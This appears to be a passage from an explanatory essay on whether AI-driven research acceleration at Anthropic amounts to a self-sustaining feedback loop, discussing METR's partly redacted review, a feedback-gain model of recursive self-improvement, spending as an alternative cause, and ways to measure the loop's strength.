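Outsiders can't settle this by reading the evidence, because some of it is redacted. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redacted parts include the details on bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would come closest to measuring A in the growth equation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said, in a statement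 reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

His reason is plausible, but it also protects the company's commercial interests, and the company was about to sell shares. Faster progress could attract investors or frighten regulators, so it isn't obvious whether Anthropic would prefer the number to be too high or too low. Its public statements had been somewhat low. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a speed-up factor of two, when two years of progress take one. In August its public risk report put the speed-up below that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was much less definite. The private version said the company had plausibly passed a factor of two, but that its central estimate was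 more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had been harsher about the previous report, finding in May (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was small and badly framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which METR then found in October. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since declared the threshold crossed in a filing for its share sale.

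The threshold concerns speed alone. A company that doubled its pace by hiring would reach it without any feedback at all.

### How strong the loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Althoff, Whitfill and Wu, ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They draw AI progress as a diagram of causes and effects, in which better models make research more productive, which leads to better models. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the effect changes when its cause changes by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, often called the gain.

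Suppose that a 10 percent better model makes research 5 percent more productive, and that research which is 10 percent more productive makes models 8 percent better. The gain is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. An initial improvement of 10 percent comes back as 4 percent, then 1.6 percent, and so on, for a total of about 17 percent. With a gain below 1, the total is

total improvement = initial improvement / (1 − gain)

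A gain of 0.5 doubles an outside improvement, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 or more, improvement sustains itself, and the total grows without limit unless something else stops it.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their model with existing data. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

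METR's later figures allow a similar calculation. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80 percent of the extra speed comes from AI, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI raises that to 2, an increase of two thirds, which means a gain of 0.4. With the same 80 percent share, METR's low estimate of the overall speedup, 1.3, gives a gain of about 0.2, and its high estimate, 3, gives about 0.5. These values assume that the feedback has already had its full effect. The gain is larger if the newest models have barely begun to help.

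Naam is more doubtful. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce a runaway. If his measure of strength is the same as the gain, the gain is now between 0.1 and 0.2, around the bottom of the range from METR's figures. His estimate fits his view that agents are much worse at real research than at tests. A gain of 0.4 would have to grow only two and a half times to produce a runaway, so the difference matters a great deal for timing.

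A loop can also speed up research greatly without sustaining itself. With a gain of 0.8, a company would move five times as fast as it would without AI, but only as long as outside improvements, such as new chips, kept coming. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this from the start of an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI systems might become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other economically valuable work. Such a loop could continue, producing models that excel at building models with high scores. This concern applies to METR's main measure, which covers tasks that are easy to check. But the index can also miss progress. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve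 for generations.

Delay affects how soon a strong loop becomes visible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research organization instead of a single AI. It includes the gain that survives the full development process, the increasing difficulty of each advance, and the time before an improvement increases research productivity. If each cycle produces 1.1 times the improvement of the one before, the improvements double in size after a little over seven cycles. That takes more than three and a half years if people need six months to train and test a new model each cycle, but only a little over seven months if a cycle takes one month. Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October, so its cycles may be getting short, although researchers don't know how much each of those models helped produce the next.

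### Money as another explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have pointed to spending as a cause of the acceleration. A company with rapidly growing revenue can hire more researchers, run more experiments and pay for more AI agents. Its progress would speed up even if AI were no better at research than before, and would slow down when revenue stopped growing.

METR's finding about training computation covers only part of this question, because chips are also used for experiments and for running agents. METR looked at headcount and spending on agents too, but the public can't see how it weighed them. Attributing progress is also difficult in principle. If Claude runs ten experiments because Anthropic can now afford ten, both Claude and the budget contributed to the results.

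Revenue can also create a feedback loop, since better models bring in money that pays for still better ones. This loop is slower than the one inside a laboratory because it depends on customers, power plants and chip factories, and investors can interrupt it. But for a few years the two loops could reinforce each other, because the revenue would pay for experiments that AI researchers otherwise couldn't run.

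Some of the field's most prominent people take the possibility of a runaway seriously. In September 2026 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion. Bengio shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. The subject is hard to dismiss as science fiction or one company's marketing when well-known academics and senior figures at both OpenAI and Anthropic write about it together. But their standing is no substitute for measuring the gain, and Pachocki and Clark work for companies whose value depends on how fast AI is expected to improve.

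METR's assessment led some forecasters to revise their views substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year. Both have followed the evidence closely, but the published evidence shows a higher speed and leaves the gain uncertain. Their forecasts also depend on the assumption that the gain will keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

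### Telling a step from a runaway

The pace of AI progress has changed before without leading to runaway growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI capability, then tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new technique that did not require AI to help with AI research.

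The doubling at Anthropic could be another such step, with a much better tool letting researchers work at twice their old speed indefinitely. Or the speed-up could still be growing. In Rodriguez's description of continued growth, two years' worth of progress takes six months, the next two years' worth takes three months, and the next takes six weeks. If two years of the old progress equals three doublings of software quality, β = 1, and AI does all the work, that sequence requires a λ/β of about 1.33. This is well within Davidson and Houlden's range, which also includes values at which the pace of progress would fall.

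The growth equation can show how long it would take to tell these futures apart. Suppose software quality now doubles every four months, twice as fast as in Epoch's earlier estimate. Suppose also that from this point AI does all the research and chips don't limit progress.

| λ/β, with β = 1 | Pace now | Pace after one year | Pace after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
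| 0.7 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A pace of 1 matches the old trend. After one year, METR could probably tell the top row from the bottom row. If its uncertainty interval were as wide as it is now, from 1.5 to 2.8, it might not be able to tell the top row from the middle row.

Other measurements could give an answer sooner. The most useful would be the rate at which software improves when computation for both training and experiments stays fixed, since that would remove the effect of money. Anthropic has some of the data, and McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis. A company could also withhold its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare their results with those of other teams. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether each model speeds up research more than the last one did, without relying on anyone's memory of how long the work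 used to take. The teams would have to work on real research, because a gain on tidy test tasks might not carry over to it.

Waiting for the overall trend to become unmistakable would take too long. In the top row of the table, there is little doubt about the trend after two years, but the equation reaches infinity after about 31 months. That would leave only seven months before the growth ran into whatever limits exist.
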